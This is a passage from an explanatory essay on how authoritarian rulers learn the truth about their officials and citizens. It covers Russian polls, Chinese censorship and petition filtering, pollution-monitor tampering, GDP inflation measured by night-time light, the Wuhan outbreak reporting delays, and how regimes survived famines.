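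The wording of the question makes an even bigger difference. In late February, 32% of Russians named Putin when VTsIOM asked an open question about which politicians they trusted, while 77% said they trusted him when asked about him directly, according to Radio Svoboda's *Росіяни перестають довіряти владі, яке значення рейтинги мають для Путіна*. The researcher Alexander Shulga considers the open question the better test, because a direct question only measures whether people can identify the acceptable answer. Gândul's *Adevărul din sondajele realizate în Rusia* reports that when his institute asked an open question in two southern regions, more people in each region trusted nobody or gave no answer than named Putin.

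Some of the difference between 32% and 77% comes from how the questions were asked rather than from falsification. In March 2015, when the list experiments found little sign of hidden opposition, 88% of Russians said they supported Putin, but only 62% included him among the five or six politicians they trusted most. Thinking of a politician's name takes more enthusiasm than agreeing with an interviewer who has just mentioned him.

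### Could a ruler run these surveys himself?

A ruler can easily afford a list experiment, and he doesn't have to publish the results. *Is Putin's Popularity Real* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2015) reports that Putin's government already conducts large surveys of its own. The government also has good reason to keep bad results secret, because survey experiments that changed what Russians believed about Putin's popularity also changed how much they supported him, apparently sincerely. The state pollster VTsIOM stopped publishing the results of its open-ended trust question this spring after they reached a record low, Vesti.bg reported in *Руският държавен социологически център спря да публикува данни за „откритото доверие* (2026), though Putin may still receive them.

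But Putin may not believe the polls he receives. VTsIOM's board includes members of the presidential administration, whose job is partly to keep his ratings high. The commentator Stanislav Belkovsky told Radio Svoboda that Putin ignores the ratings because he thinks his own staff produce them. In The Kyiv Independent's *A subtle drop in Putin's ratings carries an unusual signal*, the political scientist Mikhail Komin says that state pollsters choose samples that lean towards loyal groups rather than inventing results. Konstantin Sonin suggests in the same article that officials were using this year's bad numbers to warn the security services that blocking the internet was doing harm. If so, the polls were better evidence of a dispute among Putin's officials than of public opinion.

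In *Опросы общественного мнения*, a 2026 survey by the Russian pollster FOM, 49% of respondents thought that polling firms kept answers anonymous and 28% thought they did not. The 28% figure is probably too low, since people who distrust pollsters are less likely to talk to one. In May another pollster, VTsIOM, began conducting half of its interviews at people's homes because it was having trouble reaching some age groups by phone. This may improve its sample, but the interviewer then knows where the respondent lives.

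People have less to fear from what a foreign researcher learns, because he can't sack or arrest them. If a ruler runs a list experiment, it hides each person's answer from him but not the average. If he learns that most people in a town oppose him, he can send in more police or cut the town's budget, so even someone who understands the method may prefer to lie. The ruler could promise not to punish anyone, but he would struggle to convince people, as Soviet planners did when they asked factory managers what they could really produce.

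The foreigner's advantage is smaller in practice, because respondents usually deal with a local firm. Chinese law requires surveys with political content to be registered with the authorities and carried out by licensed organizations. The sponsor may also have only a limited effect on answers. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020) cites experiments in which Chinese citizens' answers were no more politically correct when researchers told them that the Communist Party was involved in the survey. They may not have been afraid, or they may have assumed that the party would see their answers whoever ran the survey.

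A ruler's best option may be to leave an independent pollster alone and read its results. Russia still has one, Levada, though the government has labelled it a "foreign agent" since 2016. To find out where his opponents were, the ruler would also have to pay for very large samples. A margin of error of 10 points in each of 80 regions would take about 128,000 interviews.

Even a ruler who ran a list experiment would learn only how many people supported him at the time. The 80% who supported Putin in 2015 might have been devoted to him, or might have been what PONARS Eurasia's *Why we should be confident that Putin is genuinely popular in Russia* calls "fair-weather supporters", ready to desert him at the first sign of trouble. A list experiment would count both kinds of supporter the same way.

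## China's press and petitions: letting citizens report on officials

A ruler can't use even an honest opinion poll to find out which county chief has stolen the money for a road. China has four levels of administration below the central government (provinces, prefectures, counties and townships), and officials at each level want to hide their failures from the level above. Soviet planners had the same principal-agent problem with their factory managers. The people who live beside the unfinished road already know about it and have little reason to protect the official. If the ruler lets them complain, or lets a newspaper print their complaints, they monitor officials in every village at almost no cost to him. But when a newspaper prints the complaints, his opponents also learn about the failures.

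### Oil and a free press

Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, whose later model of bad advisers they applied to Putin, worked on this trade-off with Sergei Guriev in *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (2009). Their argument runs as follows:

1. A ruler needs his officials to do their jobs well, but can't see how well they do them.
2. He can order a secret service to watch them, but the watchers may take a share of the bribes and report that all is well.
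3. Free media are much harder to buy off. If they expose bad officials, the ruler can dismiss them, and the others work harder.
4. The same media show citizens how badly the ruler himself is doing, which helps them act together against him.
5. A ruler with plenty of oil needs good officials less, because his income doesn't depend on a thriving economy. He therefore gains less from free media.

Suppose that a ruler collects 60 a year in taxes if he controls the press and 80 if he frees it, because officials work better under a free press. A free press also brings a 10% chance that he is overthrown and gets nothing. Without oil, he expects 60 from a controlled press and 0.9 × 80 = 72 from a free one, so he frees it. With an oil income of 200, he expects 260 from a controlled press and 0.9 × 280 = 252 from a free one, so he controls it. He does better by controlling the press whenever his oil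 income is above 120.

Egorov, Guriev and Sonin tested the idea with data on many countries over time, which let them control for lasting differences between countries. They found less media freedom where there was more oil, especially in non-democracies. The result held after they controlled for income, the size of government and how democratic each country was.

The pattern doesn't prove that rulers think about the press in this way. Oil money also pays for policemen and buys television stations, so a ruler who cared nothing about monitoring his officials might still silence more critics as he got richer. Russia doesn't fit the pattern neatly, because Putin's government took control of NTV, the main independent television channel, in 2001, before most of the decade's rise in oil prices.

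### Small scandals only

A ruler can also let the press report on some officials but not others. In *China's Strategic Censorship*, Lorentzen (2014) models a regime that permits investigative reports on low-ranking officials and adjusts how many it allows as social tension changes.

Suppose that 40 of a country's 100 county chiefs are thieves, and that readers will begin to blame the whole system if they learn of more than ten cases in a year. The censor can safely let through ten stories, so each thief has a 25% chance of exposure. In a year of high unemployment, a seventh story might set off protests, so the censor lets through only six, and the chance of exposure falls to 15%. Readers know that the censor holds stories back, but they don't know how many.

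These figures show that under this strategy the ruler learns least from the press when people are angriest, which may well be when his officials are behaving worst.

Lorentzen's *Deliberately Incomplete Censorship*, which sets out an earlier version of the theory, uses it to help explain why the Chinese Communist Party gave the media more freedom from the early 1990s. The party was still strong, so it may have relaxed its control because it wanted the information. This differs from a common view that journalists win freedom by pushing against a regime too weak to stop them.

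Chinese journalism in those years fits the theory fairly well. In 1994 the state broadcaster, CCTV, began showing *Focus*, an investigative programme, in prime time. Commercial newspapers went further. In 2003 the *Southern Metropolis Daily* reported that Sun Zhigang, a young designer, had been beaten to death in Guangzhou after police detained him for not carrying a residence permit. The central government abolished that system of detention within months. Within a year of the report, a local court had jailed two of the newspaper's managers for corruption, which many Chinese journalists saw as revenge.

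Reporters protected themselves by exposing officials in other provinces, who had no power over their editors. Provincial leaders complained to Beijing, which restricted the practice in the mid-2000s. The restriction served the provincial leaders' interests, but it curbed reporting by the journalists who had the least reason to fear the officials they wrote about.

### What the censors leave alone

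The best-known evidence that China censors selectively comes from King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism But Silences Collective Expression*. They built a system that downloaded millions of posts from nearly 1,400 social media services before censors could reach them, then checked which posts later disappeared. They found that people could criticize the government, but censors removed posts that might help a crowd to gather. A post that accused a mayor of theft might stay up, while censors would remove one about a protest outside his office. Censors did this work by hand at the time, and *Reverse Engineering Chinese Censorship* (King, 2014) put their number at about 200,000, in government and inside social media companies.

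The finding is consistent with Lorentzen's theory, but it can't show what the censors intended. They may have left criticism alone because they lacked the time to remove it, or because they thought that people who complain online are less likely to march. The data also exclude posts that people were too afraid to write.

Later research has narrowed the claim. In the studies that Talgatova reviews, censors also removed criticism that didn't call for action. One of these studies found that Chinese censors tolerated complaints about the government's performance more than challenges to the party's right to rule. A ruler who wanted to hear about bad officials, but not calls to replace him, would still choose roughly this policy.

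Tai (2014), in *China's Media Censorship*, examined 1,403 secret directives to the media and found that the propaganda authorities banned fewer reports and guided more of them over the years. A guided story still appears, but the authorities may tell editors which official version to use or how prominently to print it. This lets newspapers report some information, but a ruler who reads them sees facts that his own propagandists have already arranged.

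The posts that survive can be very informative. Bei Qin, David Strömberg and Yanhui Wu (2017) analysed 13.2 billion posts from 2009–13 on Sina Weibo, a service similar to Twitter, and found millions about protests and even more about corruption. Posts that accused particular officials helped to predict whom the government would later charge. Collecting such information also takes little labour. Pan and Chen (2018), in *Concealing Corruption*, cite the same three researchers' estimate that finding three years of strikes in the relevant Weibo posts would take one person a year of full-time work (2,080 hours).

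However, posts that predict a charge don't necessarily cause it. An official's rivals may post accusations because they already know that he is under investigation. In that case, the posts would predict his arrest even if no investigator had read them.

### Complaints that never reached the province

Chinese citizens can also complain to the government directly. They can visit a Bureau of Letters and Visits, which receives petitions, or use telephone hotlines, official websites and apps.

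Local officials have had reason to obstruct petitioners because, for years, superiors marked them down if too many residents took petitions to Beijing. *An Alleyway in Hell* (Human Rights Watch, 2009) documents how local governments hired men to seize petitioners in the capital and hold them in unofficial jails. Judged by the number of petitions in Beijing, the most brutal counties would therefore have looked contented.

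Complaints posted on national websites should be harder to suppress, since local officials can't delete them. But somebody still has to read them and tell the right person. Pan and Chen could study this process because, in December 2014, someone leaked the emails of the propaganda department of one prefecture, the level of government between county and province. The department's staff in J. Prefecture, as Pan and Chen call it, collected online complaints and wrote regular reports, some for the province and others only for the prefecture's own use, so Pan and Chen could compare what the staff knew with what they passed on to the province.

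The table covers January to November 2014. A county is "connected" if at least two of the prefecture's top leaders were born or had worked there.

| Complaints about | Collected | Sent to the province | Share sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any subject | 1,412 | 590 | 42% |
| Wrongdoing by the prefecture | 78 | 17 | 22% |
| Wrongdoing in six connected counties | 187 | 71 | 38% |
| Wrongdoing in six other counties | 136 | 68 | 50% |

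(The article gives 31% for the second row, but 17 is 22% of 78.)

Provincial officials saw almost as many complaints about the unconnected counties as about the connected ones, and might have thought the two groups equally bad. But the full files held 51 more complaints about the connected counties.

The content of the complaints doesn't explain the difference. The staff sent up one that accused a police chief in an unconnected county of torturing suspects into confessing. They withheld one that accused about ten officers in a connected county of beating citizens for amusement outside a building where officials were holding a provincial conference on petitions and social stability.

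After Pan and Chen allowed for other possible reasons, such as whether the writer had personal experience of the problem and whether only the province could solve it, accusing the prefecture still lowered a complaint's chance of reaching the province by 21 percentage points. The estimate for connected counties was 11 points, but a gap of that kind could fairly easily have arisen by chance. Complaints that affected groups of people were also less likely to go up than complaints from individuals, and angry complaints were less likely to go up than mildly worded ones, which made the province less likely to hear about the problems most likely to cause a protest.

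The staff met the requirement to report regularly without inventing any complaints. Their summaries of the public mood were less careful. Only 20 reports in the whole archive described it as negative, and all 20 softened that description.

The prefecture's leaders decided who in the department won promotion, so the department depended on the people it was supposed to check, as did the Soviet purchasing offices that signed for potatoes that didn't exist. The province could have searched the websites itself, since most of the complaints were still public. Pan and Chen suggest that a superior may not bother because, if a scandal breaks, he can say his subordinates hid it from him.

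One prefecture is a small sample, and the province may have learned more from telephone calls and meetings. Pan and Chen answer that other channels would have made hiding complaints riskier, so the emails should understate the problem. They also checked 54 randomly chosen prefectures and found that leaders in 45 held ranks that gave them similar career incentives. By the end of 2016, none of J. Prefecture's leaders, including those citizens had accused, had been caught up in Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign.

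Complaints can still improve local government even if most of them get stuck. For *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016), Chen, Pan and Xu sent requests for help to 2,103 county governments through their websites, and about a third replied. Counties were more likely to reply if the writer threatened to tell higher authorities or organize a protest. Even a small chance that a superior will hear of a complaint may be enough to worry an official. But the experiment measured only replies, not whether officials fixed the problems.

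### Reports for leaders only

The central government can bypass the prefecture's propaganda office by using its own reporters. Xinhua, the state news agency, has staff in every province who answer to Beijing. Besides their public articles, they write "internal references" (*neican*), confidential reports that go only to officials above a certain rank. The most sensitive reach only a few top leaders. A leader who wants something done writes an instruction in the margin, and the officials below him have to respond.

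In the example of the 40 thieves, internal reports would let the ruler read about all 40 while the public read about ten. The ruler would learn about his officials without citizens learning about one another's grievances, whereas a free press would inform both. Kołakowski thought Communist rulers could never tolerate a truthful reporting service, and internal reports are probably the closest they have come to building one.

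A Xinhua reporter who writes for the internal bulletins may answer to Beijing, but he lives in the province and needs its officials for interviews and favours. Nobody outside the government can correct his mistakes or notice when a leader ignores his reports. The bulletins also existed throughout the Great Leap Forward. Some reported hunger, but after the purges of 1957 and 1959 journalists had as much reason to be cautious as county officials did.

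Internal reports also depend on the public press more than they seem to. Reporters learn to find sources and check documents by investigating stories, and few people will spend years on this work if only a handful of anonymous readers will see it.

### After 2012

Investigative journalists have had less room to work since Xi Jinping became party leader in November 2012. Researchers at Sun Yat-sen University counted about 175 of them in China in 2017, roughly half as many as in 2011. In 2016 Xi told the state media that their surname must be "Party".

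The restrictions have spread to subjects that used to be fairly safe. *Censorship, the Media, and the Market in China* (2020) describes how the authorities curbed economic journalism and arrested people who reported bad economic news. In 2015, for example, police detained Wang Xiaolu of the business magazine *Caijing* over a report on the stock market, and he apologized on state television. Large companies, state-owned and private, have also pressed officials to suppress negative reports or paid the media to drop them. In those cases the ruler loses information about a badly run company and may gain no protection from unrest.

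A government can hide a fact from the public without hiding it from its leaders. China's statistics office stopped publishing youth unemployment in August 2023, after the rate reached a record 21.3%, but the leadership could still ask for the figure. If a reporter decides that investigating a bank is too dangerous, however, the information may never be collected, and the leaders can't get it either.

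Xi has relied more on inspectors. Between 2012 and 2022 his anti-corruption campaign punished more than four million people. Central inspection teams spend weeks in a province or a state company and invite residents to write or telephone. The inspectors don't depend on local leaders for promotion, which removes the main fault in J. Prefecture. But they are outsiders with little time to learn what local people know, and the number of punishments reveals little about how many guilty officials they missed. Beijing has also installed monitors that send it pollution readings directly, which reduces its need for witnesses.

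Some investigative reporting survives. In July 2024 the *Beijing News* revealed that tanker trucks were carrying cooking oil after fuel without cleaning their tanks in between. One of the companies involved belonged to the state grain reserve. A driver told the newspaper that the practice was an open secret in the industry, yet the central government ordered an investigation only after the story caused a national outcry. Whether regulators hadn't known or had known and done nothing, the article gave the central government information that its ordinary channels had not.

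Oil can't explain these changes, because China remained a large importer throughout. Lorentzen's model could explain the decline in two ways. A regime may permit less reporting when social tension rises, and it may also restrict the press further when more information escapes its control, for example through the internet. If readers in the earlier example have already learned of four cases online, the censor can allow the newspapers only six stories instead of ten.

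The model is hard to test because nobody has a good independent measure of social tension in China. Its defenders can say that tension fell whenever the press becomes freer and rose whenever the press becomes less free. Xi may simply value obedience more than his predecessors did, and accept that he will know less as a result.

### Reports that inform the wrong people

A story about a local official can become a national one. On 23 July 2011 two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou, killing 40 people, and workers buried part of the wreck at the scene. Weibo users published pictures and asked what the railway ministry was hiding. Propaganda officials told newspapers to stop investigating, but several carried on for days. In December the government's inquiry blamed faulty signalling equipment and bad management, and held 54 officials responsible. Public pressure had pushed the government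 towards a more honest account, but it had also shown millions of people that others were losing faith in a national ministry.

This is the same danger that Kuran and Lohmann found in crowds. A person who reads one complaint about her county learns something about its chief, but if she reads thousands like it from all over the country, she learns how many people might join her in protest.

The Soviet Union is the standard example of how letting the press criticize officials can endanger a regime. From 1986 Gorbachev encouraged journalists to expose officials who were obstructing his reforms. Within about three years they were attacking the party's whole record, and he could not easily silence them without giving up the reforms. He had also allowed competitive elections, and the economy was failing, so the press was only partly responsible for the Soviet collapse. Chinese leaders have studied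 the case closely and concluded that the party must not lose control of the media.

China's own experience suggests that limited reporting is less dangerous than that. The party let journalists and internet users expose local officials for about two decades and was never close to losing power in that time. But the journalists had no right to report, only permission that lasted as long as leaders found it useful, and a leader who felt threatened could quickly withdraw it. Rebuilding this kind of reporting would take much longer, since experienced reporters have left the profession and their sources have learned to keep quiet.

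## China's pollution and epidemic monitors: reporting that bypasses local officials

A government that distrusts its officials, who have careers to protect, and dislikes independent journalists can try to replace both with sensors and computer networks. China has done this for air pollution and infectious disease. The pollution monitors exposed years of false figures, though local officials later found ways around the monitors. The disease reporting system worked for avian flu and plague, but nobody in Wuhan used it in December 2019.

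### The day the readings jumped

Beijing has graded city leaders partly on environmental results since 2005, but for years it let the cities measure their own air. Local environmental bureaus collected the readings and sent them to the capital. Nobody there checked them, so a bureau could leave out the worst hours or write down a lower number.

In 2008 the American embassy in Beijing began posting hourly readings of fine particles on Twitter, and four consulates later did the same. Their figures were usually higher than the official ones, and they gave residents a measure that the Chinese government didn't control. Public distrust grew, and the government built an automated network that sends readings to Beijing and the public at the same time. It ordered 74 cities to join by 1 January 2013, another 116 by January 2014 and the remaining 177 by November 2014.

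*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) uses these dates to estimate how much pollution the cities had been hiding. It compares readings of PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) from just before and just after each city's switch, at 654 stations in 123 cities. Average reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average level after the switch, although the instruments for PM10 stayed the same. Satellite measurements of haze and the consulates' monitors showed no jump.

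Cities could switch before the deadline, so a dishonest city might have picked a clean season to disguise the change. In the 84 cities that waited for the deadline, the jump was larger, at 57 micrograms. PM10 determined a city's official pollution score more than 90% of the time, so officials gained little by hiding other pollutants. Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6%, and sulphur dioxide showed no clear change.

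Greenstone and colleagues tested 74 cities separately and found a statistically clear jump in 33 of them. In 12 cities, the estimated jump was above 75 micrograms. Underreporting tended to be greater in poorer and more polluted cities. Before automation, an official in Beijing who read a figure of 60 might have been looking at an honest report or at one from a city where the true level was 135. Adding a third to every report would have given 80, which is too high for the first city and too low for the second.

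To correct the older figures, the researchers trained a computer model on the years after automation to estimate PM10 from satellite readings of haze and from weather data, then used it to estimate PM10 in the years before. The corrected average was about 108 micrograms, 29% higher than the roughly 84 that cities had reported. This assumes that haze and PM10 were related in the same way in both periods. The official trend was also misleading, since average reported PM10 rose in 2012 and 2013, as cities joined the network, while the satellite data showed the air getting cleaner.

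### Cotton, water and contracts

Local officials could no longer change the numbers, but some tampered with the air reaching the sensors. Caixin's *Seven Imprisoned for Stuffing Cotton Into Air Pollution Monitors to Skew Readings* (2017) describes a February 2016 case in Xi'an, where a district environmental chief told a subordinate to "use whatever measures possible to get pollution readings down", and the subordinate stuffed cotton padding into the equipment. A court sentenced the chief to 17 months in prison and the subordinate to 19. Officials in two other cities sprayed water on their sensors, according to TRT World's *China punishes officials for tampering with air quality readings*. One was Xinyang in Henan, whose leaders had concealed the famine in 1960.

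In 2016 the environment ministry took the stations away from the cities and hired six private firms to run them. It paid the firms itself and gave each one cities in several provinces so that no firm would grow too close to local leaders. Tampering continued in some places. In Linfen, people interfered with six stations more than 100 times between April 2017 and March 2018, according to China Daily's *City told to correct problems of false air data* (2018). The national monitoring centre caught the fraud only after almost a year, when it noticed that the readings looked abnormal. A court sentenced 16 people, including Linfen's former environmental chief, China Daily reported.

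*Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) documents a method that is much harder to prosecute. Cities buy equipment and services for their own monitoring stations, and they could buy them from the firm that ran their national stations. After the reform, the chance that a city gave that firm a contract in a given quarter rose by 16.6 percentage points relative to the other five firms, from a base of 12.5%. Once a city signed such a contract, its national stations reported 3.3 to 5% less pollution, while satellite readings showed no significant change. The rise in contracts came mainly from cities whose party secretary was 57 or younger, and so still eligible for promotion. Cities that signed also punished air polluters within 15 kilometres of a station less often, relative to polluters farther away.

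Cities had found a legal way to become customers of the company the ministry had hired to monitor pollution. Even so, a distortion of 3.3 to 5% is far smaller than the one in the old figures, which were about 22% below the corrected average. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because Fisman and colleagues measured only what changed after a city signed a contract and would have missed any tampering already under way.

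Monitoring stations can also mislead when nobody tampers with them. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring*, found that local governments concentrated their efforts near the automatic monitors, where pollution fell 3.2% relative to areas farther away. The readings there were accurate, but they made the rest of the city look cleaner than it was.

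Beijing still regards the problem as serious. In September 2026 the environment minister, Huang Runqiu, announced a campaign against fraud by monitoring agencies, according to Xinhua's *China steps up crackdown on fraudulent practices in environmental monitoring* (2026). The campaign relies partly on the agencies themselves, which must first inspect their own work and list their faults, but officials will also make spot checks. The ministry also plans to expand its monitoring network from 33,000 sites to more than 50,000 by 2030 (CGTN, 2026).

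The ministry also uses satellites and AI to choose which sites to inspect. Caixin's *China Uses Satellites and AI to Ramp Up Pollution Crackdown* (2026) reports that on-site checks fell by nearly 40% in 2025, while the share that found a problem rose by 10 to 25 percentage points. This saves labour, but it doesn't prove that inspectors caught more offenders. If they used to find 20 violations in 100 checks and now find 20 in 60, the share rises from 20% to 33%.

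### Growth figures and night-time light

Satellites can also check economic statistics, though less directly. Statisticians calculate gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces, from thousands of reports, so no instrument measures it. But as people grow richer, they usually light more streets, shops and homes at night, and officials can't easily falsify satellite measurements of that light.

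*How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez 2022) compares official growth with growth in night-time light. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, the data cover 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 and include political freedom scores from the American organisation Freedom House. Suppose 10% more light goes with 3% more reported GDP in democracies but 4% more in autocracies. Then either light is related differently to true GDP in autocracies, or their governments overstate growth by a third.

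Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate annual growth by about 35%, so true growth of 2% becomes 2.7% in the official figures. The error compounds, so after 21 years at these rates, an economy that has grown by 52% appears to have grown by 75%.

Light at night might track GDP differently in autocracies, because their economies may depend more on industries that use little of it or their electricity networks may reach fewer people. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez 2017), an early draft, reports that economic structure, urbanization, electrification and the quality of statistical offices don't explain the gap. It also finds that the gap widens when governments have more to gain by exaggerating, for example before elections and in years of low growth, and when a country stops qualifying for foreign aid and so has nothing to gain from looking poor. Fixed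 differences in lighting would not produce this pattern. But the relation between light and GDP varies greatly between countries, and estimates that allow for this are markedly smaller. The 35% is also an average, so it isn't a suitable correction for a particular country's figures.

The study doesn't show that rulers are misinformed. A frightened county official may have inflated the growth rate, or the ruler may have ordered it inflated to impress voters and investors. Senior officials may also know that the figures are unreliable. According to an American diplomatic cable, Li Keqiang, who then ran Liaoning province and later became China's premier, said in 2007 that its GDP figures were "man-made" and that he relied on electricity use, rail freight and bank loans instead. The practice continued under a later party secretary, Wang Min, whom investigators found to have been involved in falsifying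 statistics. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) tests a measure of GDP manipulation on Liaoning under Wang, and finds that it rises by about 2.5 percentage points after 2010.

### What happened in Wuhan

China built its disease reporting system after the SARS epidemic of 2002–03, when local leaders were slow to pass on bad news. The system started in 2004 and cost 730 million yuan, according to the South China Morning Post's *Why did China's multimillion-dollar early warning system fail?*. A hospital enters a case on a computer, and health officials in Beijing can see it within hours. If doctors don't recognise an illness, they can report it as "pneumonia of unknown etiology", or unknown cause. In July 2019 more than 8,200 officials practised using the system in a drill.

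The timeline below draws mainly on Caixin's *How Early Signs of a SARS-Like Virus Were Spotted, Spread, and Throttled* (2020) and a New York Times investigation that the NZ Herald reprinted. Both used leaked documents and interviews.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 December 2019 | Wuhan Central Hospital receives a patient with a high fever that no medicine brings down |
| 27 December | A laboratory in Guangzhou phones the hospital to say that another patient has a new coronavirus |
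| 30 December | Wuhan's disease control offices have counted 25 cases. Two internal directives and doctors' private warnings spread online |
| 31 December | Experts from Beijing arrive, and China informs the World Health Organization |
| 1 January 2020 | A Hubei provincial health official tells a genomics company to stop testing and destroy its samples |
| 3 January | The National Health Commission bans publication about the disease and orders laboratories to hand over or destroy samples. Some of the first cases finally enter the reporting system |
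| 5 January | A team in Shanghai identifies the virus. Its leader warns the Commission that it resembles SARS and spreads through the respiratory tract |
| 9 January | The government announces a new coronavirus but plays down the risk that it will spread |
| 20 January | Zhong Nanshan, a doctor famous for his work on SARS, says on television that people are infecting one another |
| 23 January | The government locks down Wuhan |

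Officials disagree about who failed to report. According to Good Authority, Hubei officials say local disease control centres promptly told the national centre at the end of December. Feng Zijian, a deputy head of the national centre, said the direct reporting system was "not activated that expeditiously". Each side had reason to blame the other. But the national centre has said only that it "learned of" the outbreak, never that Wuhan notified it, and its director reportedly found the news on the internet.

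Hospitals could have entered the cases without anyone's permission, but they also answered to local party and health officials, and over the years had grown used to asking them before reporting anything embarrassing. Being able to report directly to Beijing made little difference to doctors whose superiors were in Wuhan. Some doctors also said they didn't know how to report an illness that was not on the standard list.

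From 3 January, Wuhan's health commission also controlled the count through its definition of a case, which required a patient to have visited the Huanan seafood market or been in close contact with someone who had. In late December the Central Hospital had admitted a 41-year-old man who had never been to the market. Patients like him were the best evidence that the virus was spreading from person to person, but the definition excluded them unless doctors could trace a link to a market patient. Wuhan reported no new infections for most of the first half of January.

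### What a faster report would have changed

Local concealment explains only part of the delay. If doctors' warnings had gone straight to Beijing on 27 December, the central government would have gained three or four days. It might have gained more if hospitals had reported the strange cases of mid-December as they saw them. But another 20 days passed between the arrival of Beijing's experts and Zhong's announcement, and during that time the central government itself banned publication.

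Wuhan's narrow definition may have misled Beijing about how fast the disease was spreading, but Beijing knew the outbreak was serious by 14 January. A memo obtained by the Associated Press shows that the head of the National Health Commission privately told provincial officials that day that it was the most severe challenge since SARS and that human-to-human transmission was possible. The public heard this six days later. The New York Times cites one study estimating that acting a week earlier could have cut infections by two-thirds, and another estimating that acting three weeks earlier might have prevented 95% of them. These reductions depended on how leaders responded to the information as well as on when they received it.

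Pollution was easier to monitor than GDP or a new disease. Scientists had defined PM10 long before any stations were installed, the instruments measure it without an official's approval, and by 2013 Beijing wanted accurate figures. GDP is harder to measure because satellites can't observe it directly, and some governments prefer a false figure. In Wuhan, someone had to decide that a few dozen cases of winter pneumonia in a city of 11 million were something new, and then put this in writing before his superiors had agreed.

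In 2013 the same system helped detect H7N9, a strain of bird flu not previously found in people, according to a paper by Chinese disease control researchers that Echowall cites. The novelty of the disease therefore doesn't fully explain the failure in Wuhan, since doctors can use the system for an unfamiliar disease if local leaders don't stand in the way. Automatic collection of hospital records might have shown the rise in severe pneumonia there without relying on a doctor brave enough to report it. But officials would still have had to investigate the rise, and on 1 January one official ordered a laboratory to stop testing.

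A laboratory error helped the warning reach Beijing. A test on the 41-year-old patient wrongly identified his virus as SARS, which Chinese doctors feared. Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at the Central Hospital, and several colleagues passed the result to friends on 30 December, and it spread widely. The authorities punished Li for "spreading rumors", and he died of the disease in February. The national disease control centre sent experts to Wuhan because people had leaked documents and test results, so stricter control of leaks would have delayed the warning further.

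## China, North Korea and Iran: why regimes survive their own disasters

The Chinese Communist Party kept a firm hold on power after the outbreak in Wuhan, as it had after the famine of 1959–61, which killed at least 16 million people. North Korea's government survived a famine in the 1990s. Iran's government killed thousands of protesters in January 2026. An air strike killed its leader seven weeks later, but the government was still in power at the end of November.

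If errors end regimes, disasters this large should have ended the ones in China, North Korea and Iran. These cases can show what a regime needs to get through a disaster, but not how dangerous errors are in general, because this section covers only regimes that survived.

### China after 1961

The party gave up much of the commune system in about a year. In 1961 it closed the communal kitchens, returned small private plots to households, let them sell produce at local markets again, and split up the communes, roughly tripling their number. From 1962 each production team, a group of 20 or 30 households, shared out its own harvest, so a team leader who inflated the yield would now go hungry along with his neighbours.

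Leaders in Anhui province went further and handed fields to individual households. Mao tolerated this while people were starving. In 1962, as harvests recovered, he stopped it and dismissed the provincial leader responsible.

The party put most of the blame on people below the national leadership. Its investigators arrested local leaders in Xinyang, where Mao said class enemies had seized power. Official accounts also blamed bad weather and Soviet demands for debt repayment. Liu Shaoqi came closest to contradicting these accounts when he told a conference of 7,000 officials in early 1962 that peasants in Hunan considered the disaster 30% natural and 70% man-made. Mao made a short self-criticism. Lin Biao, who had replaced Peng Dehuai as defence minister, told the same conference that things had gone wrong because people had not followed Mao closely enough.

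Nobody else at the top could easily accuse Mao. Liu and Zhou Enlai had helped carry out the Leap and had sided with Mao against Peng at Lushan, so investigating Mao's mistakes would have meant investigating their own.

The people who suffered most were in no position to rebel, because they were weak from hunger, they lived in scattered villages, and militiamen stopped many of them from leaving. The army might have been a greater danger to the regime, since most soldiers came from peasant families. Secret army bulletins from 1961, which Tibetan guerrillas captured and the American government later released, describe soldiers upset by news of deaths at home. The army's commanders therefore knew about the problem, but the troops stayed obedient.

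Mao regained control within a few years. In September 1962 he told the Central Committee never to forget class struggle, and the next campaign in the villages again targeted local officials. He launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966 with the support of Lin's army, and removed Liu. He led the party until he died in 1976.

### North Korea's famine

North Korea depended on cheap Soviet fuel and fertiliser, and lost them when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Harvests fell, and floods in 1995 made the food shortage worse. Estimates of how many of the country's roughly 22 million people died in the famine differ more than tenfold.

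| Source | Deaths | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| North Korean government, 2001 | 220,000 | Official statement |
| Spoorenberg and Schwekendiek, 2012 | 240,000–420,000 | Censuses of 1993 and 2008 |
| Goodkind and West, 2001 | 600,000–1 million | Death rates modelled from surveys and other famines |
| Good Friends, a South Korean charity | up to 3.5 million | Interviews with refugees |

The highest figure is probably much too high, because most of the refugees came from the northeast, where the famine was worst, and their families may have had more deaths than the average family there. The lower figures rely on censuses taken by a government that had reason to hide deaths.

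The state had fed most people outside the farms through rations that varied with their jobs. As supplies ran out, it gave priority to the army and to Pyongyang, the capital. Andrew Natsios, an American aid official, argued in *The Great North Korean Famine* (2001) that the government stopped food shipments to the northeast in 1994. North Koreans also needed a permit to leave their county, and the police put people they caught wandering in search of food, including children, in special camps. These rules kept many hungry people far from the capital, though enforcement weakened as hungry policemen began taking bribes.

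Kim Jong-il, who ruled from 1994, knew about the hunger. According to the text of a December 1996 speech, published the next year by a South Korean magazine, he complained that people roaming in search of food were creating anarchy. He blamed party officials and warned that if people had to feed themselves through markets, they would become selfish and the party would lose its base. Stephan Haggard and Marcus Noland write in *Famine in North Korea* (2007) that the government bought less grain abroad once foreign food aid began to arrive. Kim might have acted in much the same way even with better information.

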